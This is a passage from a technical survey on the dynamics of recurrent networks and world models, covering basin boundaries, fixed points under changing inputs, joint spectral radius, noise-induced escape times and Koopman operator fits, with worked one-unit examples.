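| Neighboring regions the boundary enters | random sampling |
| Shape of the boundary in those regions | surface fitted to sampled points |
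| Only one previous state for each state | encouraged in training, not guaranteed |

The fitted shape only approximates the boundary. Running a flat piece of the boundary backward through a linear region gives another flat piece, usually with a different tilt. Within one region, the boundary can therefore consist of many flat pieces, which the algorithm replaces with a single surface.

The method also assumes that each state has exactly one previous state. Otherwise, the stable manifold may have disconnected parts that the algorithm never reaches. Eisenmann and colleagues encourage unique previous states by penalizing negative Jacobian determinants in about 1 percent of the linear regions. For a network with six ReLU units, an analyst could check the determinants in all 64 regions instead.

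Eisenmann and colleagues measure the quality of a traced manifold by running sampled points toward the saddle and recording the squared ratio of each point's closest distance from the saddle to its starting distance. The score is the share of random states whose squared ratio is larger than that of every point on the manifold, minus the median squared ratio for points on the manifold. A perfect score is 1.

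| Network trained on | State variables | ReLU units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 10 | 0.97 |
| Choice between two options | 15 | 6 | 0.95 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 20 | 0.78 |
| Recordings from a cortical neuron | 25 | 6 | 0.76 |

For the Lorenz system, the median for points on the manifold was 0.12, so a typical point never got closer to the saddle than about 35 percent of its starting distance. Part of this may come from the test itself, since small errors grow along the saddle's unstable direction.

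These results still help explain a network. In the neuron model, the boundary between the basins of rest and repeated spiking is a 24-dimensional surface, which can't be found by plotting a grid of starting states. Eisenmann and colleagues estimate that the resting state is about 1.2 from this boundary and the lowest point of the spiking cycle about 2.3, so it takes a smaller disturbance to start the spiking than to stop it at that point in the cycle.

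However, the algorithm can overestimate the distance if it misses a saddle or a piece of the boundary. This matters for a safety proof because a state that looks safe may then belong to another basin. Restricting the search to regions that the training data visit keeps the computation manageable but makes such omissions more likely. The method also fails when chaotic dynamics fold the manifold into a fractal.

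A traced boundary can still help an analyst choose a candidate region for a Lyapunov function, which a solver can then check. For the neuron model, the dynamics would add only six binary variables to a mixed-integer program, although the Lyapunov function would need binary variables of its own.

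## Analysing a network driven by inputs and actions

The attractors and certified regions described so far are for networks with constant input, but an agent's world model receives a new action at every step. Since fixed points depend on the input, a world model with four actions has four sets of fixed points, and one with continuous actions has a set for each possible action. Analysts have to find these sets and then work out what happens when the input changes before the state has settled.

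### Fixed points for each input

The procedure extends the search for a single input:

1. Choose representative inputs. If there are only a few discrete actions, use all of them. For continuous actions, use a grid that includes the limits of the permitted range.
2. Search for fixed and slow points under each input, starting from states that the network visits under any of the actions.
3. Change the input in small steps and follow each point as it moves.
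4. Record the inputs at which points appear, vanish or change stability.

A small change ε in the input moves a fixed point by about (I − J)⁻¹Bε. Adding this shift to the old position gives a first guess for the new one, which a few steps of Newton's method can correct. The point can change stability when an eigenvalue of J reaches modulus 1. If the eigenvalue equals 1, two fixed points are usually merging. If it equals −1, or if a complex pair reaches modulus 1, a cycle usually appears or disappears around the point.

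The matrix I − J has no inverse where two fixed points merge, so the first guess fails there. The usual remedy is to treat the input as another unknown and follow the curve of solutions around the turn, much as Katz and Reggia's method follows a directional fiber.

For the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u), this gives:

| Input u | Lower attractor | Its eigenvalue | Repeller | Upper attractor |
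|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.958 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.958 |
| 0.3 | −0.908 | 0.35 | −0.311 | 0.978 |
| 0.5 | −0.802 | 0.71 | −0.585 | 0.986 |
| 0.6 | none | – | none | 0.989 |

The lower attractor vanishes in the merger described earlier, when u is about 0.5328. By symmetry, the upper attractor vanishes at −0.5328, so the unit has two attractors only while the absolute value of u is below this threshold. The lower attractor also moves more per unit of input as it approaches the merger, by about 0.1 near u = 0 and about 1.2 near u = 0.5.

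In a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the random sample z is an input alongside the action a. In one common version, z has 32 variables with 32 possible values each. That makes about 10⁴⁸ combinations, too many to search for fixed points under each one. Analysts could hold z at a value from a typical situation, or recompute its most likely value from h at every step. They could also let the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, set a at every step. These choices define different maps, which may have different fixed points, so a report of an attractor in an RSSM should specify the map used.

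### How long an input has to last

At u = 0.6, the one-unit network has a ghost near h = −0.74 in place of the lower attractor, and the smallest change in state per step there is about 0.034. If the unit starts at −0.9575, it is at −0.146 after 11 steps and at 0.299 after 12. If the input returns to zero after 11 steps, the state falls back to the negative attractor, but if it returns to zero after 12, the state is already positive and the stored bit flips.

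The required duration depends strongly on the size of the input:

| Constant input | Steps needed to flip the bit |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 26 |
| 0.6 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |

Whether the bit flips also depends on the timing of the input. If the unit receives 0.6 for six steps, zero for six steps, then 0.6 for six more, the bit doesn't flip, because the state returns almost completely to −0.9575 during the pause. If the input alternates between 0.6 and 0 forever, the state settles into a cycle between about −0.855 and −0.937. The fixed points for 0.6 alone would suggest that an input of 0.6 always erases a negative bit.

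The earlier proof that a stored bit survives every sequence of inputs within ±0.3 also works for inputs up to the threshold of ±0.5328. The next state of this unit increases with both h and u. If h is at least 0.7071 and u is at least −0.5328, the next state is at least tanh(0.8814), which is 0.7071. So no sequence of inputs within ±0.5328 can flip the bit once the state is above 0.7071. The threshold computed from the fixed points therefore holds for changing inputs here, but this argument relies on the map being increasing.

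### Two actions that store a bit only together

Larger networks can respond to a sequence of actions in a way that the fixed points of the individual actions don't reveal. Take two tanh units:

h₁(t+1) = tanh(0.5h₁(t) + 2h₂(t) + u₁(t))

h₂(t+1) = tanh(2h₁(t) + 0.5h₂(t) + u₂(t))

Action A sets the inputs to (−0.5, 10), and action B sets them to (10, −0.5). The input of 10 saturates one unit, so its output is 1 to at least six decimal places.

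Under action A alone, the second unit stays at 1 and the first follows h₁(t+1) = tanh(0.5h₁(t) + 1.5). The slope of this map never exceeds 0.5, so it has one fixed point, and every starting state converges to (0.963, 1). By symmetry, action B has a single attractor at (1, 0.963), so the network cannot store anything permanently under either action alone.

Suppose the agent alternates between actions A and B. After action A the state is (x, 1), and action B turns this into (1, tanh(2x)). Action A then applies the same function again and moves the result back to the first unit. The unsaturated value therefore follows h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), which is the one-unit network without input. It converges to 0.9575 or −0.9575 depending on its sign, so the network stores a bit as long as the actions alternate.

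If a plan alternates the two actions and the bit is negative, the state moves back and forth between (−0.9575, 1) and (1, −0.9575), far from both actions' attractors. An analyst who certified only the areas around those attractors would have certified nothing about this plan.

### Jacobians along a trajectory

To follow a small disturbance while the input changes, we multiply the Jacobians at the states the network actually passes through:

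δ(T) ≈ J(T−1) ⋯ J(1)J(0)δ(0)

Here J(t) is the Jacobian at the state and input of step t. A small change ε in the input at step s changes the state at step T by J(T−1) ⋯ J(s+1)B(s)ε. None of these states has to be near a fixed point.

When the one-unit network flips its bit under an input of 0.6, a small initial disturbance first shrinks to about a quarter of its size in four steps, then grows to 4.3 times its original size by step 12. If the input ends around then, the result is sensitive to the starting state. If the input continues, the disturbance shrinks quickly again as the state approaches the upper attractor, where the eigenvalue is 0.046.

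A Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of the growth per step over an infinitely long trajectory. *KPFlow* (2025) points out that it measures long-term stability along a trajectory instead of stability at a fixed point, and that it also has a finite-time version. In this example the long-term exponent is negative, but the average over the first 12 steps is positive, about 0.12. A planner that looks ahead 12 steps depends on this finite-time value.

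### All sequences at once

A trajectory shows the effect of only one sequence of actions. The joint spectral radius covers all sequences. For a set of matrices, it is the limit, as k grows, of

max |J(k) ⋯ J(2)J(1)|^(1/k)

where the bars denote the largest factor by which the product can stretch a displacement, and the maximum runs over every way of choosing the k matrices from the set. It gives the fastest long-run growth per step that any sequence can produce.

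In the two-unit network, consider the alternating trajectory whose unsaturated value stays at zero. Its Jacobians are

J for action A: rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0)

J for action B: rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5)

Each matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0, so applying either one repeatedly makes a disturbance die out. Alternating them turns (1, 0) into (0, 2) and then (4, 0). No other sequence produces faster long-run growth, so the joint spectral radius is 2.

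Suppose a region is convex, no permitted input takes the state out of it, and the joint spectral radius of all the Jacobians the network can have there is below 1. Then any two states in the region converge if they receive the same inputs, whatever the sequence. For a single unit, the joint spectral radius is the largest absolute slope. In the one-unit network with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, no state above 0.802 can fall below that value, and the slope there is at most about 0.71, so the distance between any two of these states shrinks by at least 28 percent per step.

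The joint spectral radius is hard to compute for larger sets. For any k, it is at least the k-th root of the largest eigenvalue modulus among all products of k matrices from the set, and at most the k-th root of the largest stretching factor among those products. But with 18 actions and one Jacobian per action, there are about 3.6 trillion products of length 10. Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2000 that no algorithm can decide for every finite set of matrices whether the joint spectral radius is at most 1.

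Control engineers study the same problem as a switched system, in which the rule for the next state changes over time. They can prove stability by finding a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every action, or by requiring each action to last for a minimum time. In the two-unit network, changing the action can double a disturbance, and each further step with the same action at least halves it. If the agent holds every action for at least three steps, disturbances shrink overall and the network can't store the bit. A developer could impose such a limit on a planner, but an agent that has to react quickly may need to change actions sooner.

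### Excitable networks

Some networks receive only brief pulses and spend most of their time without input. *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* (Ceni, Ashwin and Livi, 2019) describes the computation in these networks as a graph. The nodes are the network's attractors when it has no input, and an edge from one attractor to another means that a disturbance of limited size can move the network from the first to the second. The excitability threshold of an edge is the distance from the first attractor to the nearest part of the second one's basin. In the one-unit network, this threshold is 0.9575 in both directions.

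A disturbance in the nearest direction may be impossible to produce with the available inputs. Ceni and colleagues therefore define an input-driven threshold, which counts only states that the network can reach from the attractor in one step with a permitted input. Their algorithm estimates it as follows:

1. Find the attractors without input by minimizing the speed.
2. Run the network on its task and record how each pulse moves the state when it is near an attractor.
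3. Find the few directions that account for most of these movements.
4. Place a grid of states around the attractor in these directions, run the network from each without input, and record where it settles.
5. For every other attractor reached, take the distance to the nearest grid state that led there.

They also compute the share of escaping grid states that lead to each attractor. An edge is easy to use if this share is large and the threshold is small.

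Ceni and colleagues applied this to networks of 500 units that stored two bits. The attractors lay in a plane, and the state stayed close to it most of the time, but the pulses pushed the state out of the plane, and the switches needed three dimensions. Keeping only the directions with the most variance would have removed part of the switching mechanism.

The graph also helped explain errors. One network had two more attractors than the task required, which its low mean squared error of around 10⁻³ did not reveal. At one point its output was visibly wrong because the state had settled at an extra attractor with output (−0.84, −0.40) instead of the one for (−1, −1). The extra attractors otherwise acted as substitutes for the correct ones, and later pulses tended to bring the state back to a correct one.

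The thresholds are estimates because the grid of states can miss small parts of a basin. For the 500-unit networks, the grid had 12 states along each edge of a cube 18 units wide, so neighboring states were about 1.6 apart. The one-step definition also excludes transitions that need sustained input. If the only inputs available to the one-unit network are 0 and ±0.6, no single step crosses the border, so the graph has no usable edge. Holding an input of the right sign for 12 steps would still flip the bit.

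Ceni and colleagues use only fixed points as nodes but note that cycles could also serve. The rhythm-switching networks of Yamaguti and Nakamura would need cycles, because a 0.1-second pulse selects one of four rhythms, which the network must then maintain for 4.4 seconds with zero input. A world model is harder to describe this way, because its agent acts at every step and there may be no natural "zero input" at which to define the nodes.

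### Averaged actions in navigation networks

Xu and Barak faced this problem with their navigation networks, in which the agent moves at every step and the network receives the chosen move as an input. To find the attractors, they recorded states while the agent explored, then ran the network further while feeding it the average of all four moves. The moves cancel out, so the network's estimate of the agent's position should not change.

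They tested how well the states decoded position after different numbers of extra steps, comparing states from new trajectories with the 15 nearest relaxed states. They didn't wait for the state to settle completely, because the position might slowly drift to a few isolated points. For a network trained to encode position, accuracy began to fall after about 25 steps, which they took as a sign that further relaxation leads to irrelevant fixed points. The attractor they report for this network is therefore a set of slow points that is useful for about 25 steps. It consists of four approximate planes, one for each wall the agent could have met last.

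Averaging is a reasonable way to find a memory that the actions update, but the agent never takes the average action. A nonlinear network's response to the average input can also differ from the average of its responses to the individual inputs. For the one-unit network, the inputs 2 and −2 average to zero, and an input of zero preserves the bit forever. An agent that chose between 2 and −2 at random would soon overwrite the bit, because two identical inputs in a row set it to their sign.

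### A state that follows a moving fixed point

If the input changes gradually and the network contracts quickly, the state can stay close to a moving fixed point. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) reports this in the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network (Darlow et al., 2025). The version studied has 4,096 neurons and classifies images. It processes fixed image features for 50 internal steps, and at each step it selects which parts of the image to weight most. It computes its answer from a running record of which neurons were active together.

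This record changes at every tick, so Hannagan froze it, along with the image features and each neuron's recent history. He then repeated the update until the state stopped changing, which it did for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and tick. The largest eigenvalue modulus at these fixed points was typically 0.15 and never above 0.95, so all of them are attracting. He also restarted the frozen map 3,456 times from random states and from states belonging to other images. Every run reached the same fixed point as before, which is good evidence against a second basin of attraction but doesn't rule one out.

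In the running network, the fixed point moves at every tick, and the state follows one tick behind. The average distance from the state to the current fixed point was 41.4, compared with 5.9 to the previous one. We can estimate this lag. If the fixed point moves by d per tick and each update multiplies the distance to it by λ, the distance settles at

d / (1 − λ)

Hannagan measured typical values of 37 for d and 0.11 for λ, which put the state 41.6 away from the moving fixed point. With λ = 0.99, that distance would be 100 times d. The description works here because this network contracts so strongly, and it would work badly along directions that store memories.

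Freezing the record also removes part of the computation. When Hannagan held the neurons' state fixed after tick 10 and let the record keep accumulating, accuracy at the last tick fell from 73 percent to between 2 and 3 percent. The answer depends on the whole path, which no single fixed point contains. Attraction was also present before training, so the network didn't learn it from the images. Training made the map more non-normal, so it can temporarily amplify disturbances more. These results come from one trained ImageNet model and two small ones, all of them image classifiers rather than world models.

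### What is known about recurrent world models

No published study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have searched a trained Dreamer-type model for fixed points or computed the eigenvalues of its recurrent Jacobian, although one could be easy to miss in such a large literature. The closest evidence is in *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026). They trained RSSMs on four simulated control tasks and let each model predict 50 steps ahead without observations. In a two-dimensional projection of the model's state, predictions that started from unfamiliar states moved toward regions common in training. *Biased Dreams* calls this an attractor behavior.

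An ensemble of five extra networks predicted the model's next state, and their disagreement served as a measure of uncertainty. For unfamiliar starting states, the disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the level for familiar ones, while the error in the predicted body positions continued to grow. A planner that relied on the disagreement would therefore become more confident as its predictions became worse. The models also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator.

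The measured errors are convincing, but the evidence for an attractor is weaker. Berger and colleagues describe the attractor analysis as qualitative and leave a formal account to future work. Trajectories can converge in a two-dimensional projection but stay apart in other dimensions. The agent's policy also chose the actions in these predictions, so the convergence may partly come from the policy. A good running policy should return a disturbed body to its normal gait in the simulator too.

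Fixed-point analysis could help distinguish between these explanations. An analyst could hold the action constant, look for attractors of the recurrent part alone, and compare them with the attractors that appear when the policy chooses the actions. For a running gait, the analyst would have to look for cycles as well as fixed points.

Other work uses Jacobians or stability conditions to improve world models rather than explain them. Sonigra and Kumar (2026), in *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics*, trained DreamerV3 with an added penalty on the Jacobian of the encoder's probabilities for z with respect to h and the encoded observation. This Jacobian doesn't show how h develops over time. The penalty raised the average score on tasks with physical measurements as input by 17.7 percent relative to DreamerV3. They estimated the Jacobian's size from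 random projections, without computing the full matrix, which suggests that similar measurements of the recurrent Jacobian would be feasible. *Koopman Dreamer* (2026) instead constrains the eigenvalues of the latent dynamics as part of the model's design.

*LeHami* (2026) proves that its model has no attracting fixed points, but the model was designed to make this proof possible. The map that advances the latent state preserves volume, whereas an attracting fixed point would shrink the volume of any small ball of states around it. Searching the map for stable resting states would therefore be pointless. On its own, the map also can't bring different starting states to the same resting state, as friction does in many physical systems.

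### World models without a compact recurrent state

The world models Dreamer 4, V-JEPA 2 and DINO-WM predict with transformers, so they have no small vector h that summarizes the past. This limits how far these results apply.

We can still write such a model as a repeated map if we treat its whole window of past steps as the state. Each update removes the oldest step and adds the new prediction. With a window of 16 steps and 1,000 numbers per step, this state has 16,000 entries. A fixed point under a constant action is a window of identical steps from which the model predicts the same step again. Information about steps older than the window survives only if the model copies it into each new prediction, so an analyst looking for long-term memory would have to study what the predictions pass on from one window to the next.

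## Estimating how long a noisy network stays near an attractor

In the networks discussed so far, the current state and input fully determine the next state. Many world models sample part of their state at random, as DreamerV3 does with z, which adds noise to the recurrent state h at every step. *Noise-induced escape from bifurcating attractors* (2009) shows that in a one-dimensional map, such noise can make the state fluctuate around an attracting fixed point for a while and then leave its basin. An attractor that holds the state only temporarily is called metastable. Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so it makes every attractor metastable unless the basin covers the whole state space. A guarantee for such a network must therefore give the probability that the state stays in the basin for a given number of steps.

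For the one-unit network, we can add the noise after the tanh:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) + ξ(t)

Each ξ(t) is an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

### The spread around one attractor

Near an attractor, the displacement follows δ(t+1) ≈ Jδ(t) + ξ(t). If Σ is the covariance matrix of the displacement and Q is that of the noise, one step turns Σ into JΣJᵀ + Q. The spread stops changing when

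Σ = JΣJᵀ + Q

This is the discrete Lyapunov equation, which standard software solves directly. With J transposed, it also gave the quadratic Lyapunov function. Along a single direction with eigenvalue λ, the stationary variance is σ²/(1 − λ²). At the one-unit attractor, the standard deviation is only 1.01σ, because the network removes most of each push within a step. With λ = 0.99, it is 7.1σ. With λ = 1, there is no stationary variance, and a value stored on a line of fixed points typically drifts by 10σ over 100 steps.

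Non-normal Jacobians spread the noise further. If the Jacobian has rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.8), and each unit receives independent noise of variance σ², the first unit's stationary variance is 95σ². An estimate from the eigenvalue 0.9 alone would be 5.3σ².

In a linear network, this covariance also determines how long the state typically stays before a rare escape. *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes* (2012) proves that, for weak Gaussian noise, how fast the escape time grows as the noise shrinks depends only on the region and the stationary covariance. In one dimension, the state takes roughly exp(d²/(2s²)) steps to leave an interval that extends a distance d on each side, where s is the stationary standard deviation. For the network linearized at 0.9575, with the basin boundary at 0, this is exp(0.446/σ²). The real network escapes much sooner, because tanh pulls the state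 back less strongly as it nears the boundary.

### The cost of an escape

Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed a theory of escape from the late 1960s that takes the nonlinear dynamics into account. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, derives its main results for continuous time and notes that the theory also covers discrete time. The probability density of a Gaussian kick of size k is proportional to exp(−k²/(2σ²)). Since the kicks are independent, their densities multiply, and a path has a density proportional to exp(−S/σ²), where

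S = ½ Σ (h(t+1) − tanh(2h(t)))²

S is called the action, and here Σ means a sum over the steps of the path. The barrier V is the lowest action of any path, however long, from the attractor to the edge of its basin. The mean escape time is then

T ≈ exp(V/σ²)

in the sense that σ² ln T approaches V as the noise goes to zero. According to *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008), the same exponent describes the typical escape time as well as the mean.

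The cost of reaching 0 from 0.9575 depends on the number of kicks:

| Kicks | Lowest action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 |
| 2 | 0.357 |
| 3 | 0.329 |
| 4 | 0.319 |
| no limit | about 0.31 |

On the most likely two-step path, the first kick moves the state to 0.241, the network brings it back up to 0.448, and the second kick takes it to 0. Because a path's likelihood depends on the square of each kick, two medium kicks are more likely than one large one, even though the network undoes part of the first. When σ is 0.1, the two-step path is about 25,000 times more likely.

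On the best path, each kick equals the previous one divided by the slope of the map at the state between them (Demaeyer and Gaspard, 2013, *Trace formula for activated escape in noisy maps*). The kicks therefore grow about sixfold per step close to the attractor, where the slope is 0.166, and roughly halve close to 0, where it is nearly 2. The best four-step path passes through 0.69, 0.28 and 0.11 before it reaches 0, and its second kick is the largest.

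Small changes in the noise have a huge effect on the escape time:

| Standard deviation σ | Variance σ² | exp(V/σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | about 2,300 steps |
| 0.14 | 0.02 | about 5 million steps |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | about 3 × 10¹³ steps |

Halving the variance squares the number of steps, and halving the standard deviation raises it to the fourth power. The linear system's estimate is about 30 times too long at σ = 0.2 and about 800,000 times too long at σ = 0.1. Using the local covariance would therefore far underestimate the risk of escape from this memory.

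The escape time is also sensitive to the weights. Increasing the weight from 2 to 2.02 barely moves the attractor but lengthens the escape time by roughly 60 percent at σ = 0.1. A reduced model that predicts ordinary trajectories well can therefore still give a badly wrong escape time.

### Escapes that the fixed points don't reveal

In larger networks, finding the barrier requires searching over paths through a high-dimensional space. If a system has an energy function and the noise is equal in every direction, the height of the lowest saddle above the attractor gives the barrier. Recurrent networks with asymmetric weights generally have no energy function.

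Yan illustrates the difficulty with a version of the Maier-Stein model, a pair of differential equations with attractors at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and a saddle at the origin. A parameter β controls how strongly the flow rotates between them. When β exceeds 3, the least-action path from an attractor to the saddle curves away from the horizontal axis, and its action is below the 1/4 of the straight path. The fixed points and their Jacobians do not depend on β, so an analyst who had only those could not detect this change.

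### From an exponent to a guarantee

The theory gives the exponent but not the factor that multiplies the exponential. Demaeyer and Gaspard derive this factor for one-dimensional maps, writing the escape rate as A exp(−W/σ²), where W is the barrier. They compared their formula with simulations of two maps and estimated relative errors of under 5 percent for W and around 25 percent for A. The error in W matters more when the noise is weak. At σ = 0.1, a 5 percent error in a barrier of 0.31 changes the predicted escape time by a factor of nearly five.

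Yan also warns that, at a realistic noise level, escapes may not usually follow the path with the lowest action. A route with slightly higher action can be more common if it has many more variants, which could easily happen in a network with thousands of units.

A proof needs a bound that holds at the actual noise level. For the one-unit network, a simple bound follows from the fact that a state above 0.4407 stays above it as long as no kick is below −0.266. At σ = 0.05, a Gaussian kick falls below −0.266 with probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the probability of escape within 1,000 steps is at most about 0.00005. At σ = 0.1, the probability of such a kick is 0.4 percent per step, which makes the bound useless over 1,000 steps, although the barrier suggests that the bit lasts for trillions of steps. The bound is loose because it counts every large kick as an escape, while most real escapes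 need several in a row.

*Exit times for some nonlinear autoregressive processes* (2019) uses an upper bound on the mean escape time, equal to 2M divided by the smallest probability, over all starting states in the region, of escaping within M steps. For the one-unit network with σ = 0.2 and M = 1, the bound is about 7 million steps. An upper bound can prove that a memory will fail, but a safety proof usually requires a lower bound.

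### A Markov chain over the attractors

If escapes are rare, we can describe the network by the attractor it is near and the probability of moving to each of the others. This description is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. For weak noise, the probability of moving from attractor i to attractor j is roughly exp(−Vᵢⱼ/σ²), where Vᵢⱼ is the lowest action of any path from i to j.

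The chain is justified when escape takes much longer than settling. The network then forgets how it arrived at an attractor long before it leaves, so its history doesn't affect where it goes next. With no input, the one-unit network gives a chain with two states and the same flip probability p in each direction. The probability that the original bit is still stored after n steps is

½(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ)

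If the network switches between its two attractors with probability p = 1/2,300 at each step, the probability that the stored bit is correct is 91 percent after 230 steps and 57 percent after 2,300, which is only slightly better than chance.

A constant input of 0.3 makes the two attractors unequally stable. The barrier is about 0.09 for leaving the negative attractor and 0.60 for leaving the positive one. At σ = 0.1, the escape times are roughly 8,000 and 10²⁶ steps, so the chain is a good description, and the network ends up at the positive attractor almost permanently. At σ = 0.2, the estimated escape time from the negative attractor is only about 9 steps. The network can take about that long to settle, so treating the negative attractor as a separate state of the chain is no longer justified.

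Eigenvalues don't show which attractor the network will occupy most. Yan simulates an ecological model with two stable states, A and B. The model recovers from small disturbances faster at B (slowest rate 0.0927) than at A (slowest rate 0.0474), yet it spends over 64 percent of its time near A. The simulation uses stronger noise than the theory assumes because transitions would otherwise be too rare to count.

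With three or more attractors, the escape barrier of each one isn't enough to predict which the system will occupy most. In another of Yan's examples, the attractor with the highest barrier is not the most occupied, because the system rarely reaches it. For each attractor, we consider every tree of transitions that leads to it from all the others, add up the barriers along each tree, and take the smallest total. When the noise is weak, the system spends most of its time in the attractor with the lowest total.

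To make a safety argument, an analyst could mark some attractors as unsafe and compute the probability that the chain reaches one within a given time. The result would be a proof only if each transition probability had a proven upper bound and the chain included any attractors that the fixed-point search missed.

### Recurrent networks with noise in their dynamics

The barrier calculation requires a model of the noise as well as the dynamics. Pals and colleagues learn both from data using variational sequential Monte Carlo, which runs many candidate trajectories and repeatedly favors those that fit the recording. When they tested the method on data from networks with known noise, it recovered a noise covariance close to the true one. The estimated noise level was wrong when they used too few candidates or drew candidates without using the current recording.

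The inferred noise level changes the explanation of the data. Pals and colleagues suggest that their model of the scalp recordings needs only three dimensions because simple dynamics with noise can produce activity that a deterministic model can explain only with complicated chaos. A deterministic model could therefore use extra dynamics to explain a random transition between attractors. However, they assume that the noise acts only in the directions that the low-rank weights can reach. They also judge their models by features such as the distribution of states and the power spectrum, which provide little information about rare escapes.

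Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, instead choose a low-dimensional stochastic equation and train a low-rank network to reproduce it. One 256-unit network has four attractors in a plane, and an input tilts the energy landscape so that the state moves to a chosen attractor. Other networks, with 128 units, cycle through three, four or five attractors in a preferred order without any change in input.

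Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues design the cycling by adding a rotating flow that leaves the long-run distribution of states unchanged. Two systems can therefore spend the same share of time near each attractor but visit them in different orders, so an analyst has to count transitions, not just measure occupancies, to estimate the Markov chain from data.

### State-dependent and discrete noise

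All of the calculations for the one-unit network assumed noise of constant size. Suppose the noise enters before the tanh instead:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + ξ(t))

Like any small input, the noise is then reduced to about a twelfth of its size at the attractor, but almost all of it gets through near 0. Rewriting the network in terms of half the tanh's input turns it into the earlier one with half the noise, so the true barrier is 4 × 0.31, or about 1.24. The local covariance at the attractor would overestimate it at about 64. Freidlin-Wentzell theory can handle noise that varies with the state, as long as each kick is measured relative to the noise at the state where it occurs.

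An RSSM is harder to analyze because the distribution of z depends on h, z may push h in only some directions, and the actions change the dynamics from step to step. *Most probable escape paths in periodically driven nonlinear oscillators* (2022) notes that the theory primarily covers dynamics that don't change over time, with noise in every direction. According to the paper, no rigorous escape-time estimate was known for the driven systems it studies. *Freidlin-Wentzell type exit-time estimates for time-inhomogeneous diffusions and their applications* (2025) extends the estimates to equations that change over time, but these are still diffusions, with continuous noise.

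In DreamerV3, z is discrete, so the Gaussian formula can overestimate or underestimate the escape time. If each kick to the one-unit network is 0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability, the network never leaves the positive state once it is above 0.4407. For Gaussian noise with the same variance, the estimated escape time is about 140 steps. If the kicks are ±0.3, escape becomes possible, but from 0.9575 it takes twelve negative kicks in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 4,096.

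The uniform distribution that DreamerV3 mixes into z has a similar effect. With 32 possible values per variable, a 1 percent mixture gives every value a probability of at least 1 in 3,200 at each step. If one particular value were enough to push the state out of a basin, that value would be drawn at least 11 times on average in 36,000 steps of free prediction. If three variables had to take particular values in the same step, the minimum probability would be about 1 in 33 billion per step.

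Since the mixture is only a training aid, an escape it causes may not be a prediction about the environment. An analyst could run the model with and without the mixture and count the escapes. If a million steps near an attractor produce none, and the escape rate is constant, the rate is below about 3 per million steps at 95 percent confidence. The probability of escape within 1,000 steps is then below about 0.3 percent, without any assumption about the shape of the noise. Much smaller probabilities would take too long to measure this way.

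## Fitting one linear model to the whole network

Local linearization gives a separate linear system for each fixed point, and none of them describes the whole network. We can instead fit a single linear system to the network's behavior everywhere. Bernard Koopman showed in 1931 that a nonlinear system becomes linear if we follow functions of the state instead of the state itself. However, this usually takes infinitely many functions.

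### The Koopman operator

An observable is a function g that assigns a number to every state, such as the value of one unit or the network's output. The Koopman operator K turns g into a new observable, whose value at h is the value that g will have one step later:

(Kg)(h) = g(F(h))

For the one-unit network without input, K turns the observable h into tanh(2h) and the observable h² into tanh²(2h). K is linear even when F is nonlinear, because applying K to the sum of two observables gives the same result as applying it to each one and adding the results.

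An eigenfunction of K is an observable g that K multiplies by a constant λ, so g(F(h)) = λg(h). After t steps, its value is λᵗ times the original. If a few eigenfunctions are enough to recover the state, a small linear system reproduces the network's dynamics exactly. *On Lie-Algebraic Conditions for Finite-Dimensional Koopman Bilinear Embeddings of Control-Affine Systems* (2026) similarly defines a finite-dimensional Koopman linear embedding in continuous time as a finite set of smooth observables that together identify the state and follow a linear differential equation.

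The pair of equations that illustrated spectral submanifolds, ẋ = −x and ẏ = −4.5y + x², has such an embedding. Since x² decays at rate 2, the three observables x, y and x² follow a linear system exactly. Its eigenfunctions are x, x² and y − 0.4x², with eigenvalues −1, −2 and −4.5. The linearization at the fixed point also has the eigenvalues −1 and −4.5, while −2 appears only because x² is the square of the eigenfunction x. Products of eigenfunctions are always eigenfunctions, so a network can have many more Koopman eigenvalues than separate mechanisms.

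### Dynamic mode decomposition

For a trained network, analysts estimate the operator from data. Peter Schmid introduced dynamic mode decomposition in 2010 to analyze fluid flows, and Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley published the extended version in 2015. The extended version works as follows:

1. Run the network and collect snapshot pairs, each consisting of a state h and the next state h′.
2. Choose a dictionary Ψ, which is a list of observables, and compute Ψ(h) and Ψ(h′) for every pair. This is called lifting the states.
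3. Find the matrix A that minimizes the sum of |Ψ(h′) − AΨ(h)|² over all pairs. The solution is A = Ψ(H′)Ψ(H)⁺, where the columns of the two matrices are the lifted snapshots and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of A. A left eigenvector w gives an approximate eigenfunction wᵀΨ.
5. Fit a second matrix C that recovers the state from Ψ(h). For each right eigenvector r, the vector Cr is a mode, the pattern across units that grows, shrinks or rotates with that eigenvalue.

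In the plain version, Ψ(h) is just h. In the extended version, the dictionary might contain polynomials. In *Koopman-informed recurrent neural networks*, Bolager, Čukarska and colleagues (2024) propose using tanh units with randomly sampled weights. If the network receives inputs, they fit an additional matrix for a second dictionary of input functions.

### The fit fails on the one-unit network

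We can apply the plain version to the one-unit network, with states spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best slope is the integral of h·tanh(2h) divided by the integral of h², which is about 1.23. This model explains 97 percent of the variance in the next state, but it predicts that every nonzero state diverges. Starting from the positive attractor at 0.9575, the model's state reaches 7.3 after ten steps.

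The slope also depends on which states we include:

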